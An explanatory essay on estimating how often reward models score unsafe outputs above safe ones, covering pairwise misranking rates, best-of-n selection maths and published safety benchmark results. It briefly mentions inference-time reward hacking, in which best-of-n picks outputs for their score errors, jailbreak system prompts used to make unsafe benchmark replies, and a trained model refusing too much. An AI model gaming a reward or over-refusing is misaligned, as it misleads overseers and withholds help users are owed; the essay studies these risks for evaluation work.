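# Estimating how often a reward model ranks unsafe outputs above safe ones

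## What exactly is being estimated?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an output and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better outputs. Developers of language models use these scores where they would otherwise need people to rate millions of texts. The scores help determine which outputs users see and which outputs a model learns to produce, so a reward model that scores an unsafe output above a safe one can put the unsafe one in front of a user or train a model to write more like it. At least three different numbers could describe how often a reward model makes this ranking error, and they can differ widely on the same data.

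### How a reward model gets its scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a new part at the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common design as a transformer (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) with a "scalar head" that outputs one number, which developers usually read at the final token of the text. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, uses a reward model made by adding a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of an existing 72-billion-parameter chat model. Training took one pass through the training data, since longer schedules had done no better.

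The training data are comparisons. Each record holds a prompt, an output that a person or an AI evaluator preferred, and an output that the same judge rejected. Developers collect comparisons because, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes, it is often easier to say which of two outputs is better than to put a calibrated number on either. To get from comparisons to scores, most of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y on prompt x, y⁺ for the preferred output and y⁻ for the rejected one:

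P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten points to the score of every output for one prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged. A score of 2.4 has no meaning by itself, and an output that scores 2.4 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 1.1 on another.

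The formula also contains no term for safety. The scores reflect whatever the judges of the pairs rewarded, which can include confidence in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators at OpenAI who favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. The same paper examines a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, with no unsafe requests in the data. On prompts that called for a refusal, the model's scores did not separate perfect refusals from replies with disallowed content.

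### Where the scores go

One use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The system draws n outputs for a prompt from a language model (the generator), scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The number n is the budget. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 used best-of-n in its "high compute" mode.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether a safe output outscores an unsafe one by 0.01 or by 10. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the choice unchanged, and the same holds for any transformation that keeps the order. All n candidates answer the same prompt, so only the order within that prompt matters.

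However, the position of an unsafe output in the ranking matters a great deal. An output's score quantile, u, is the share of the generator's outputs for the same prompt that score below it. When best-of-n draws that output alongside n − 1 others, it selects the output only if all the others score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), ignoring ties. At n = 16, an unsafe output at u = 0.5 is selected about once in 33,000 such draws, while one at u = 0.99 is selected 86% of the time. A reward model can therefore rank many low-scoring unsafe outputs above safe ones while best-of-n almost never returns an unsafe output.

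The other main use is reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's outputs and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The size of the scores matters as well as their order, because the adjustment depends on how far an output's score is above or below the average. High-scoring mistakes again cause most of the harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the process, with one prompt and a simple stand-in for the language model. An output that scores below the initial average generally doesn't become more probable, so an error in its score usually does no harm. A bad output with the top score can come to dominate the model's behaviour, and one with a middling score can still slow training. "Bad" here means low in true reward, and unsafe outputs are only one case of that.

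### Three quantities, five outputs

Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's private messages. The generator has only five possible replies, all equally likely, and a safety judge (a person, classifier or language model) has labelled each one safe or unsafe.

| Output | Content | Score | Label | Score quantile u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Polite advice on using the partner's saved password | 3.1 | unsafe | 0.8 |
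| B | Declines and suggests a conversation | 2.4 | safe | 0.6 |
| C | One-line refusal | 1.7 | safe | 0.4 |
| D | Rambling but workable guide to hidden tracking software | 0.6 | unsafe | 0.2 |
| E | Suggests threatening the partner | −0.9 | unsafe | 0 |

The base unsafe rate p, the probability that a single draw from the generator is unsafe, is 3/5, or 0.6. Most real generators have a much lower unsafe rate, but a high one keeps the arithmetic short.

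The pairwise misranking rate, θ, is the probability that a random unsafe output scores above a random safe output for the same prompt, with ties counted as half. For example, three unsafe outputs (A, D and E) and two safe ones (B and C) make six unsafe-safe pairs. If A scores above both safe outputs, and D and E score below both, then θ = 2/6, or 0.33. Random scoring would average 0.5, so on this measure the reward model looks mediocre but somewhat useful.

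The unsafe selection rate, A_n, is the probability that the output returned by best-of-n is unsafe. At n = 1 there is nothing to choose from, so A_1 = p = 0.6. At n = 2, best-of-n returns A when at least one of the two draws is A (probability 0.36), D when both draws come from D and E and at least one is D (0.12), and E when both are E (0.04), so A_2 = 0.52. At n = 10, the generator has very likely produced A at least once, and A beats everything, so A_10 = 0.89. Selection by this reward model therefore lowers the unsafe rate slightly at n = 2 and raises it substantially at n = 10, although θ is 0.33 throughout. The formula that connects pairwise errors to selection comes later.

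An auditor may care less about unsafe outputs as a class than about the rank of one particular harmful output, such as D, the guide to tracking software. D ranks fourth of five, with u = 0.2, and best-of-10 returns it with probability of about 0.0001. This is reassuring about D but is no evidence about A. Rank here means the position among everything the generator can produce, and a position among a handful of comparison outputs is only an estimate of it.

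Published work also includes measures that have similar names to θ but differ from it slightly. Mu and colleagues report an "error rate" for reward models, which is the share of comparisons involving an ideal output in which the other output scored higher. If B is the ideal reply in the table, the reward model gets one of B's four comparisons wrong, so the error rate is 25%. If the curt refusal C had scored above B, that would also have counted as an error, although both are safe. The "ranking accuracy" that Shang and colleagues define allows several rejected outputs per example and counts the example as correct only when the preferred output scores above all of them. If B is preferred and A, D and E are rejected, the example counts as incorrect. One has to check which outputs were compared before treating any such figure as an estimate of θ.

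### The pairwise rate as an area

Many papers report the same information as θ in the form of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, we accept every output that the reward model scores at or above some threshold, and lower that threshold from the very top. At each threshold, we plot the share of unsafe outputs accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of safe outputs accepted on the vertical axis. When safe outputs count as positives, these shares are called the false positive rate and the true positive rate, respectively.

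In the example, A passes the gate first, so the curve starts by moving a third of the way to the right at height zero. It then rises to full height with B and C, and runs along the top to the far corner with D and E. The area under the curve is 2/3, because the curve is at full height over the last two thirds of the width, and θ is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

This is no accident of the example. Each unsafe output moves the curve one step to the right, and the height at that step is the share of safe outputs that score above it. The area is the average of those heights, in other words the probability that a random safe output scores above a random unsafe one. A tie between a safe and an unsafe output moves the curve diagonally, which leaves half of the corresponding rectangle underneath, hence the convention of counting ties as half. So, with safe outputs as positives:

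θ = 1 − (area under the ROC curve)

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, write the area as this kind of pairwise probability, ties included. Dorner and colleagues use it for the chance that the correct one of two answers gets the higher score. Both papers are about correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems, where a scoring model is called a "verifier", but the identity is arithmetic and holds for any two labels. The area does depend on which label counts as positive. If unsafe outputs are the positives, as they naturally would be in a detector of unsafe text, and a higher score still counts as evidence for the positive label, the area in the example is 1/3, which equals θ.

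### Relative to which prompts, which generator, which judge?

Each of these quantities depends on the reward model, the set of prompts, the generator and its sampling settings, and the definition of unsafe.

The base unsafe rate can depend heavily on the choice of prompts and judge, as results from Mu and colleagues show. For a chatbot trained only for helpfulness, an automated grader found disallowed content in 13% of outputs on OpenAI's internal test prompts. The same kind of grader found it in 31% of outputs on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On the same WildChat prompts, the rate was 26% with a moderation model as judge and 14% with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier. For a second chatbot, trained with human safety data, the automated grader gave the lowest rate, 0.2%, and Llama Guard 2 gave the highest, 1.2%. Because the order of the judges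 reversed, one cannot correct for the choice of judge simply by treating one as strict and another as lenient.

θ depends on the generator because it averages over the safe and unsafe outputs the generator produces, weighted by how often it produces each one. Dorner and colleagues therefore define the ROC curve for one fixed prompt and one fixed generator. Raising the temperature, which gives less probable words a larger chance, changes the mix of outputs. Some of the new unsafe outputs may be clumsy and score low, while others may be fluent and score high, so θ and A_n can both change even if the reward model stays the same.

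### Within a prompt, then over prompts

Sriraman and Block analyze one fixed prompt and note that averaging over prompts can come at the end. The overall unsafe selection rate is then the mean of A_n across prompts, weighted by how often users send each prompt if that is known. The pairwise rate θ is harder to average because it is undefined for a prompt on which the generator produces only safe outputs. Such a prompt has A_n = 0 but no safe-unsafe pairs to compare. An average of θ therefore covers only the prompts with both kinds of output, and may describe a different set of prompts from the average of A_n.

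Pooling pairs from different prompts can change the estimate. Suppose the example also had a second prompt, with four safe outputs that all score above one unsafe output, so that its θ is 0. The mean of the two prompts' rates is 0.17. Pooling the within-prompt pairs gives 2 errors in 10, or 0.20, because the first prompt has more pairs and so gets more weight. Comparing every unsafe output with every safe one, across prompts as well, makes 24 pairs, and the rate then depends on how the two prompts' scores compare. It is 0.17 if all the second prompt's scores lie above those of the first and 0.58 if they all lie below, although best-of-n would return the same outputs in both cases. Mu and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the ideal output's score from the others for the same prompt before plotting. The definition in Kim and colleagues does not require the two answers to come from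 the same problem. That is reasonable for their verifier, whose scores share a scale because they are estimated probabilities of being correct, but Bradley-Terry scores have no common scale across prompts.

Even a correctly computed mean can describe very different situations. If the mean A_n over a hundred prompts is 0.01, every prompt might have a rate of 0.01, so any user gets an unsafe output about once in a hundred requests. Alternatively, ninety-nine prompts might have a rate of zero and the last a rate of one, so anyone who sends that prompt gets an unsafe output every time.

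## How often do current reward models prefer the unsafe output?

Error rates on published safety tests range from about 3% to well over 40%, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests. For example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a publicly available reward model, gets 4% of the safety comparisons wrong in *RM-Bench* (2024) but fails 40% of the items in the harder of the two harmlessness tests in *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

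In each test, an item consists of a prompt, one output that the test's makers consider best, and one or more that they consider worse. The reward model passes an item if it gives the best output the highest score, and its error rate is the share of items it fails. Interpreting that rate requires knowing who produced the outputs, how often random scoring would fail, and whether the "worse" outputs are actually unsafe.

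### Refusals against compliance

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item is a pair of outputs, so random scoring is wrong half the time. Error rates can vary a lot between the five parts of its safety category. One reward model built on Mistral-7B averages 13.3% error across the category, with 18% and 1% on the two sets of refusals and 38% on Do Not Answer, a collection of questions that a language model should decline. A second model has a lower average error, 10.3%, but also gets 38% of the Do Not Answer pairs wrong.

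*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the stricter successor to RewardBench, compares one refusal with three outputs that comply with the request. The refusal has to outscore all three, so random scoring fails 75% of the time. The team adapted the 450 safety prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline at least in part. Twelve language models generated the outputs. Most recent models refused when they should, so the team included a model with intentionally low safety and used system prompts to jailbreak others (get them to comply anyway). GPT-4o graded the outputs against a rubric for each category, and the team checked every item by hand.

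Some of the material labeled "unsafe" here is fairly mild. Malik and colleagues' example is a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and a mistake on it counts as much as one on any other prompt. Some of the privacy violations are also fake, because the jailbreaks included instructions to make up answers to questions such as where Bill Gates lives.

Among the 21 leading models in the paper, the highest safety score is 96.9%, or 14 failures in 450 items (an error rate of 3.1%). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with that count, runs from 1.9% to 5.2%. The runner-up has 15 failures, and a one-item difference doesn't show which model is better. The median model fails 7.8% of the items (interval 5.6% to 10.6%), and the worst fails 11.9%. These scores date from mid-2025, and newer reward models may do better.

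An item counts as failed if at least one of the three unsafe outputs beats the refusal. For a model that scores each output separately, a 3.1% failure rate therefore means that the model ranks between 1.0% and 3.1% of the individual safe-unsafe pairs in the wrong order. The figure would be 3.1% if all three unsafe outputs beat the refusal in every failed item.

A reward model's overall score is a poor guide to its safety. Among the reward models Malik and colleagues trained, one built on Qwen 7B Instruct has a higher average over all six subjects (73.3) than one built on Llama 8B Instruct (70.5), but it fails 20.2% of the safety items, compared with 8.0% for the Llama model. Training data accounts for part of the variation in safety failures. Two reward models built on the same base model, Tulu 8B SFT, but trained on different collections of preferences fail 18.9% and 12.0% of the safety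 items.

### Errors that favour no unsafe output

Some safety tests also contain harmless prompts, where the right output is an answer and the wrong one is a refusal. XSTest, which supplies two of the five parts of *RewardBench*, has both kinds of prompt. The Mistral-based model gets 2.6% of the pairs wrong when the prompt calls for a refusal, and 13.6% when it calls for an answer. Wrongly preferring a refusal can make a system annoying or useless, but it doesn't expose anyone to an unsafe output. Averaging the two figures gives 8.1%, about three times the model's error rate on prompts that call for a refusal.

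*RM-Bench* gives one safety figure per model. It takes its prompts from the same pool as RewardBench, as Malik and colleagues note, and varies the style and length of the outputs. Random scoring is again wrong half the time. Among nine of the higher-ranked models, the median error rate is 10.4% and the lowest is 4.3%, for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Since the pool includes harmless prompts, these figures are not rates of preferring unsafe outputs. Accuracy also depends on the style variations. Across chat, mathematics, code and safety together, the Skywork model is right on 89.0% of the easy pairs but on only 46.6% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. It is unclear how much of that drop applies to unsafe outputs.

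RewardBench 2 has the opposite limitation. Every safety item in it calls for a full or partial refusal, so a reward model that gave its highest scores to anything resembling a refusal would have a misranking rate θ close to zero on these prompts. It would still be a poor choice for best-of-n sampling, because it would select a refusal to a harmless question whenever one of the n samples was a refusal.

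### Closer calls

Error rates are much higher when the choice is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,021 harmful prompts, mainly from WildChat, and sorted them into 12 categories such as hate, privacy and violent crime. They left out any prompt that an early Mistral model had answered harmlessly. Twelve language models then wrote replies, and GPT-4 scored each reply for harmlessness on a five-point scale. The team made 7,064 pairs of replies whose scores differed by less than 2.5 points, which excluded the most lopsided comparisons. They also made 1,677 lists, in which the reward model has to score one reply above two to five worse ones. Random scoring fails on half of the pairs and on 67% to 83% of the lists, depending on their length.

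Of the 19 models in the results, eight are reward models in the sense used here, and the others are chat models that act as judges. The best of the eight, Starling-RM-34B, gets 20.5% of the pairs wrong and fails 32.6% of the lists. The medians are 30% and 45%. Counting prompts instead of pairs gives Starling's pairwise error rate an interval of roughly 18% to 23%. This is the cautious choice because there are around seven pairs per prompt, and a reward model may well make the same mistake on several of them. Treating all 7,064 pairs as independent would give a margin of about one percentage point.

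It's hard to say how many of these errors favour an unsafe output, because the test wasn't designed to separate safe outputs from unsafe ones. If two replies are equally harmless, the one that offers more guidance gets the higher score, so a reward model can lose a point by preferring a curt refusal to a considerate one. The labels are also debatable. When three people compared a sample of the pairs, their choices matched GPT-4's in 78% of cases, against 89% for RewardBench's safety pairs, so a 20% error rate measured against these labels can't be taken at face value. On a separate set of comparisons where all three annotators agreed, GPT-4 matched them 98% of the time, which suggests that most of the disagreement concerns pairs that people find difficult too.

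The averages also hide large differences between kinds of harm. All the models that Zhou and colleagues examined by category were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual topics, some were right more than 70% of the time, while others did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues also argue that it is hard for a reward model to do well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, citing a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings among the top ten models. I would put little weight on that number, because ten models is a small sample and selecting those with the best combined scores tends to produce a negative correlation even if none exists in the wider population.

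*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Its reward model takes a written safety policy and the conversation as input, and bases its score on the probability of "safe" compared with "unsafe" as the verdict. On pairs from Safe-RLHF, a collection in which people chose the safer of two responses, the model's error rate is 23.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model was trained on other pairs from the same collection, so its error rate may be higher on unfamiliar data. Both responses in a pair may break the policy, in which case an error means preferring the worse of two unsafe outputs.

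The same comparison includes two safety classifiers. Llama Guard 3 gets 40.6% of the pairs wrong and ShieldGemma 41.0%, although both are reasonably good at labelling single responses as safe or unsafe. Jiang and colleagues think this is because classifiers tend to give probabilities very close to zero or one, which makes it hard to rank two responses with the same label. A classifier's labelling accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work as a reward model.

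Their other two tests have the model score a single response under a strict and a lenient wording of the same policy, and check whether the safety score is lower under the strict wording. The error rates, 21.8% and 35.2%, measure how often the model fails to follow changes in policy, not how often it scores an unsafe output above a safe one.

### One reward model on four tests

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B appears in three of the papers, so we can use it to compare the tests fairly directly. The table gives its error rate on each test, next to the lowest and median rates for the groups of models described above.

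| Test | Random scoring | Lowest | Median | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RM-Bench*, safety | 50% | 4.3% | 10.4% | 4.3% |
| Malik and colleagues, safety | 75% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, pairs | 50% | 20.5% | 30% | 24.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, lists | 67–83% | 32.6% | 45% | 39.7% |

Sampling noise can't explain the differences. The confidence interval is 4.7% to 9.4% for the second row and about 21% to 27% for the third, even with the cautious count. Both rows use the same reward model, so the cause has to be the prompts, the outputs, the labels or the format. I suspect that obvious refusals are easier to tell from obvious compliance than broadly similar replies are from each other, but these results don't isolate that factor.

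### Testing confidence instead of errors

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, instead test whether a reward model becomes less confident in the preferred output when the pair is altered, so their results are not error rates. They calculate confidence by converting the score gap in each pair into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then alter the pair, for example by adding typos or changing the format of the replies, and calculate the confidence again. A statistical test checks whether the average confidence has fallen by more than chance would explain. The audit covers ten kinds of alteration and corrects for the false alarms that come from running many tests.

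Confidence can fall without any misranking. Suppose a safe output scores three points higher than an unsafe one, and typos reduce the gap to one point. The confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.73, but the safe output still scores higher, so θ and the best-of-n choice between these two outputs stay the same.

The reverse case is more worrying for anyone interested in rare failures. Suppose a hundred pairs all have a confidence of 0.90, and an alteration raises 98 of them to 0.92 but lowers the other two to 0.10. The average rises slightly, so a test for a fall in average confidence would find nothing wrong, even though the reward model now ranks the unsafe output higher in 2% of the pairs. The method of Zang and colleagues can show that a reward model is sensitive to typos or formatting in general, but estimating how often unsafe outputs win would also require counting the pairs that flip.

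### Why none of these is the misranking rate of a deployment

θ depends on the outputs of one generator, but the benchmarks use outputs that people collected from many language models and then filtered. Even with perfect labels, a reward model's error rate on a benchmark would apply only to that collection and could differ from θ.

As a made-up example, suppose a reward model misranks 1% of pairs in which the unsafe output is crude and 30% of those in which it is subtle. On a test where 90% of the unsafe outputs are crude, the error rate is 3.9%. If a developer then uses the reward model with a well-trained generator whose unsafe outputs are rare but 80% subtle, θ is 24.2%. Both rates are correct for the same reward model, and they differ only because subtle outputs make up 10% of the unsafe outputs in the test and 80% of those from the generator.

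Some evidence suggests that the method used to produce bad outputs affects how hard they are for reward models to catch. In the factual accuracy part of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble catching mistakes that models made naturally than mistakes that a system prompt had told them to make. This result is about false statements, not unsafe ones. But some of the unsafe outputs in the same benchmark also come from special system prompts, and these may well be easier to spot than the unsafe outputs a deployed model produces without such prompts.

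The same paper reports that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were trained from, or from related models. A benchmark with outputs from a dozen different models averages over this preference. Developers often build a reward model and a generator from the same family, so in a deployment the preference could raise the scores of safe and unsafe outputs equally or affect one group more.

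Curation can also make a test too pessimistic. Zhou and colleagues removed easy prompts and lopsided pairs, so a generator that gave clear refusals most of the time might well have a lower θ than their figures suggest. The proportions of safe and unsafe outputs are also artificial. Every safety item in RewardBench 2 has three unsafe outputs and one safe one, but a generator with a 1% unsafe rate on a prompt would produce that mix in about four of every million sets of four outputs.

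### Counting harmful winners directly

Running best-of-n and labeling the selected outputs would show how often it returns something unsafe. Two of the benchmark papers include best-of-n runs, mainly to check whether their benchmark scores predict performance in use.

Malik and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt from one generator and let 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the outputs they chose. The seven tasks included mathematics, code, factual recall and following instructions, but none measured harm, so the correlation is no evidence that the safety score predicts how often a reward model prefers an unsafe output.

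Zhou and colleagues came closer by having each reward model choose the best of five outputs on prompts that included AdvBench, a standard set for testing safety against adversarial attacks. The five outputs came from a single generator in some runs and from five different generators in others. They then ranked the reward models by how safe their choices were and compared this ranking with the one from their benchmark. The two rankings agreed somewhat, and more closely than when the benchmark ranking came from RewardBench. But a rank correlation doesn't give the unsafe selection rate A_5, because it would be the same whether the best reward model chose a harmful output for one prompt in a thousand or three in ten.

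Jiang and colleagues examined outputs after reinforcement learning with a reward that combined a safety score and a helpfulness score. In one set of experiments, they trained one copy of a Mistral model with safety scores from their own reward model, and another copy with safety scores from an ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model. The Llama model is worse at ranking the Safe-RLHF pairs, with 35.8% errors against 23.7% for their reward model. Yet training with the Llama model led to safer outputs in all five settings. Under the policy for an Arab publisher, for instance, the outputs scored 0.92 on the paper's safety measure, against 0.77 with their reward model. The outputs were also less helpful in every setting, and the team suspects that training with the Llama model made the Mistral model refuse too much.

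## Why does the pairwise error rate not settle what best-of-n returns?

Even a perfect benchmark would supply only the pairwise misranking rate θ. If we also know the base unsafe rate p for the prompt, we can calculate exactly how often best-of-2 returns an unsafe output. For larger n, θ and p are consistent with a wide range of unsafe rates. Given the same generator and two reward models with the same θ, best-of-n can return almost nothing unsafe with one model and return unsafe outputs more often with the other than the generator would produce them without selection.

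### Two candidates

Take one prompt and draw two outputs. With probability p² both are unsafe, and best-of-2 has to return an unsafe output whatever the scores are. With probability 2p(1−p) one is unsafe and the other safe, and the unsafe one wins with probability θ. If both are safe, nothing can go wrong. So:

A_2 = p² + 2p(1−p)θ

For the five replies about a partner's messages, with p = 0.6 and θ = 1/3, this gives 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, the same as counting the cases one by one. The formula also holds when there are ties, because θ counts them as half and best-of-n breaks them at random.

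The formula is exact for two candidates because θ is the probability that an unsafe output outscores a safe one, and a mixed pair involves one such comparison. With three candidates, θ is no longer enough. Suppose the draw contains one unsafe reply and two safe ones. The unsafe reply is returned only if it outscores both safe replies. In the example, the probability of this is still 1/3, because the polite advice on using a saved password outscores every safe reply and the other two unsafe replies outscore none. It would be θ², or 1/9, if the two comparisons were independent. Predicting what happens with many candidates therefore requires knowing whether the errors are spread over all the unsafe outputs or concentrated in a few that outscore every safe one.

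### Which part of the ranking counts

The score quantile u makes this precise. Let q(u) be the probability that an output at quantile u is unsafe, and ignore ties for the moment. By definition, the quantile of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a draw at quantile u beats the other n − 1 with probability u^(n−1), as we saw earlier. Any of the n draws could be the winner, hence a factor of n. Adding up over all quantiles gives:

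A_n = ∫₀¹ q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *Whether or Where?* for the average true quality of the selected output, and the unsafe rate is the special case where quality is a yes-or-no label. They credit the groundwork to Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), who replace scores with quantiles in the same way in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

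The five replies, each occupying a fifth of the scale, provide a check. q(u) is 1 from 0 to 0.4 (the two low-scoring unsafe replies), 0 from 0.4 to 0.8, and 1 above 0.8. At n = 10, the integral is 0.4¹⁰ + (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 0.89 as before, and comes almost entirely from the top fifth.

The term n·u^(n−1) is a weight that always adds up to 1. At n = 1 it is flat, so the integral is the average height of the curve, p. At n = 2 the weight rises in a straight line from the bottom of the ranking to the top. At n = 64, 47% of it lies above the 99th percentile and about 0.1% lies in the lower nine tenths of the ranking. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a quick way to find the winner's average percentile. If we draw n + 1 outputs and set one aside at random, that one is the highest of all with probability 1/(n+1), so the winner among the rest beats it with probability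 n/(n+1). At n = 64 the winner therefore outscores 98.5% of the generator's outputs on average.

This also explains what θ leaves out. Knowing p and θ is equivalent to knowing A_1 and A_2, the averages of q(u) with a flat weight and with a weight proportional to u. Infinitely many curves share both averages. A_64 is the average with a weight proportional to u⁶³, and it can differ almost without limit among those curves.

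### The same θ with opposite results

Suppose a generator gives an unsafe output 1% of the time on some prompt, and two reward models both have θ = 5%. Under model A, the scores of the unsafe outputs are spread evenly over the lowest tenth of the safe scores, so the highest-scoring unsafe output beats only 10% of the safe outputs and the average one beats 5%. Under model B, 5% of the unsafe outputs score above every safe output and the other 95% score below all of them. A benchmark that draws random safe-unsafe pairs from this generator would give both models the same error rate.

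With model A, best-of-64 returns an unsafe output only if all 64 draws come from the bottom 10.9% of the ranking (the 1% that are unsafe, plus a tenth of the 99% that are safe). The probability of that is below 10⁻⁶¹. With model B, 5% of the unsafe 1% rank above all other outputs, which is one in 2,000 of the generator's outputs. Best-of-64 returns one of these whenever it draws one, and the probability of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.9995⁶⁴, or 3.15%.

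| Budget n | Unsafe selection rate, model A | Unsafe selection rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 16 | practically 0 | 0.80% |
| 64 | practically 0 | 3.15% |
| 256 | practically 0 | 12.0% |

At n = 2 both models cut the unsafe rate by a factor of nine, so an audit at that setting would not distinguish them. Model B's unsafe rate then rises with every extra candidate, and from n = 21 onwards it is higher than that of a random draw from the generator. Khalaf and colleagues compare this kind of reversal to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. As the number of candidates grows, it becomes more likely that the winner was selected because of an error in its score.

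Model B is also the worst case for its p and θ. At large n, moving an unsafe output from the middle of the ranking to the top adds far more to its chance of selection than moving another from the middle to the bottom takes away. With θ fixed, the most harmful arrangement pushes every unsafe output to one end or the other. For any reward model and any n of at least 2, this gives:

A_n ≤ 1 − (1 − pθ)ⁿ + [p(1−θ)]ⁿ

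When p is small, the right-hand side is at most about n·p·θ. A pairwise rate therefore still limits A_n at large budgets, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to n. To guarantee an A_64 below 0.01% at p = 1%, θ must be below about 0.016%. Even the best reward model on the safety items of RewardBench 2 misranks more than sixty times that share of pairs.

Sriraman and Block find the same factor of n in a more general setting. Their pairwise error covers any two outputs from the generator, so it also counts disagreements with the true preferences about two safe outputs. They measure performance by how often the selected output would beat a fresh draw under the true preferences. The reward model's mistakes contribute n times the pairwise error to their bound, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method limited to drawing and scoring outputs can avoid this kind of loss in every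 case.

The best evidence on how often real reward models resemble model B concerns correct and incorrect answers, not safe and unsafe ones. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 outputs per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of outputs by score was correct less often than the average output. All six were on a set of Python programming problems and had poor overall ranking accuracy, between 39% and 54%. Overall ranking accuracy predicted where a smaller budget would help about as well as a measure taken from the top of the ranking (areas under the ROC curve of 0.972 and 0.983). A smaller budget helped in only nine of 130 tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a bad pairwise rate is a useful warning in practice.

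A good pairwise rate is weaker evidence. In one of the same team's simulations, a score whose noise was largest for the worst outputs still had a ranking accuracy of 83%. But the true quality of the selected output peaked at n = 32 and had fallen by 0.6 at n = 512, on a scale about 3.5 points wide. As n grows very large, that score ends up selecting the worst outputs available. The shape of q(u) near the top determines how soon such a decline begins, and seeing it requires labeling high-scoring outputs, for instance to estimate A_n from a pool.

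### What the base rate guarantees by itself

One guarantee needs no information about the reward model. Since u^(n−1) is never more than 1, dropping it from the identity can only make the integral larger, and what remains is n times the average of q(u):

A_n ≤ n·p

Best-of-n can return an unsafe output only if it draws one, and n draws contain n·p unsafe outputs on average, so the probability of returning one is at most n·p. The exact probability of drawing at least one is lower, at 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. When p = 1% and n = 64, the cap is 64% and the exact probability is 47%. If the reward model always ranked unsafe outputs above safe ones, best-of-n would return an unsafe output 47% of the time, and no reward model could make that rate higher.

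The same reasoning works for any set of outputs, including a single one. Sriraman and Block use the single-output version, in which best-of-n makes no output more than n times as probable as it was under the generator. If a generator writes working instructions for a nerve agent once in a billion draws on some prompt, best-of-64 will return them at most 64 times in a billion, however highly the reward model scores them. The mean of A_n over prompts is also at most n times the mean of p, even if the prompts differ greatly.

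Still, the cap is only as accurate as the value used for p, and it is uninformative once n reaches 1/p. It also doesn't guarantee that selection lowers the unsafe rate. At n = 64, Model B stays far below its cap of 64% but triples the unsafe rate.

### When there is no safe output to choose

The two terms in the formula for A_2 correspond to two kinds of failure, which can be separated at any budget n. With probability pⁿ, all the candidates are unsafe, so the reward model cannot pick a safe one. The rest of the rate, A_n − pⁿ, comes from draws in which at least one candidate is safe but the reward model picks an unsafe one. For the five replies, the all-unsafe part is 0.36 of the total 0.52 at n = 2, but only 0.006 of 0.89 at n = 10, so nearly every failure at the larger budget is a ranking error.

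A better reward model can reduce only ranking errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for best-of-n, no reward model does better than one that ranks every output correctly. Even that model returns an unsafe output when every candidate is unsafe, which happens with probability pⁿ if each draw is unsafe with probability p. Extra draws help when p is well below 1, because pⁿ shrinks quickly. But at p = 0.99 and n = 64, all the candidates are unsafe more than half the time, and at p = 1, extra draws don't help.

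Now suppose that 1% of prompts yield only unsafe outputs and the other 99% yield only safe ones. A perfect ranker returns an unsafe output for 1% of prompts for any n. No prompt has a safe-unsafe pair, so θ is undefined. If a few other prompts do have such pairs, the perfect ranker orders them all correctly and its measured θ is zero, but it still returns an unsafe output for every prompt that yields only unsafe ones. Putting the averages p = 1% and θ = 0 into the formula for A_2 would give 0.01%, a hundred times too low. The formula applies to a single prompt, so we have to compute A_2 for each prompt and then average the results, rather than averaging p and θ first.

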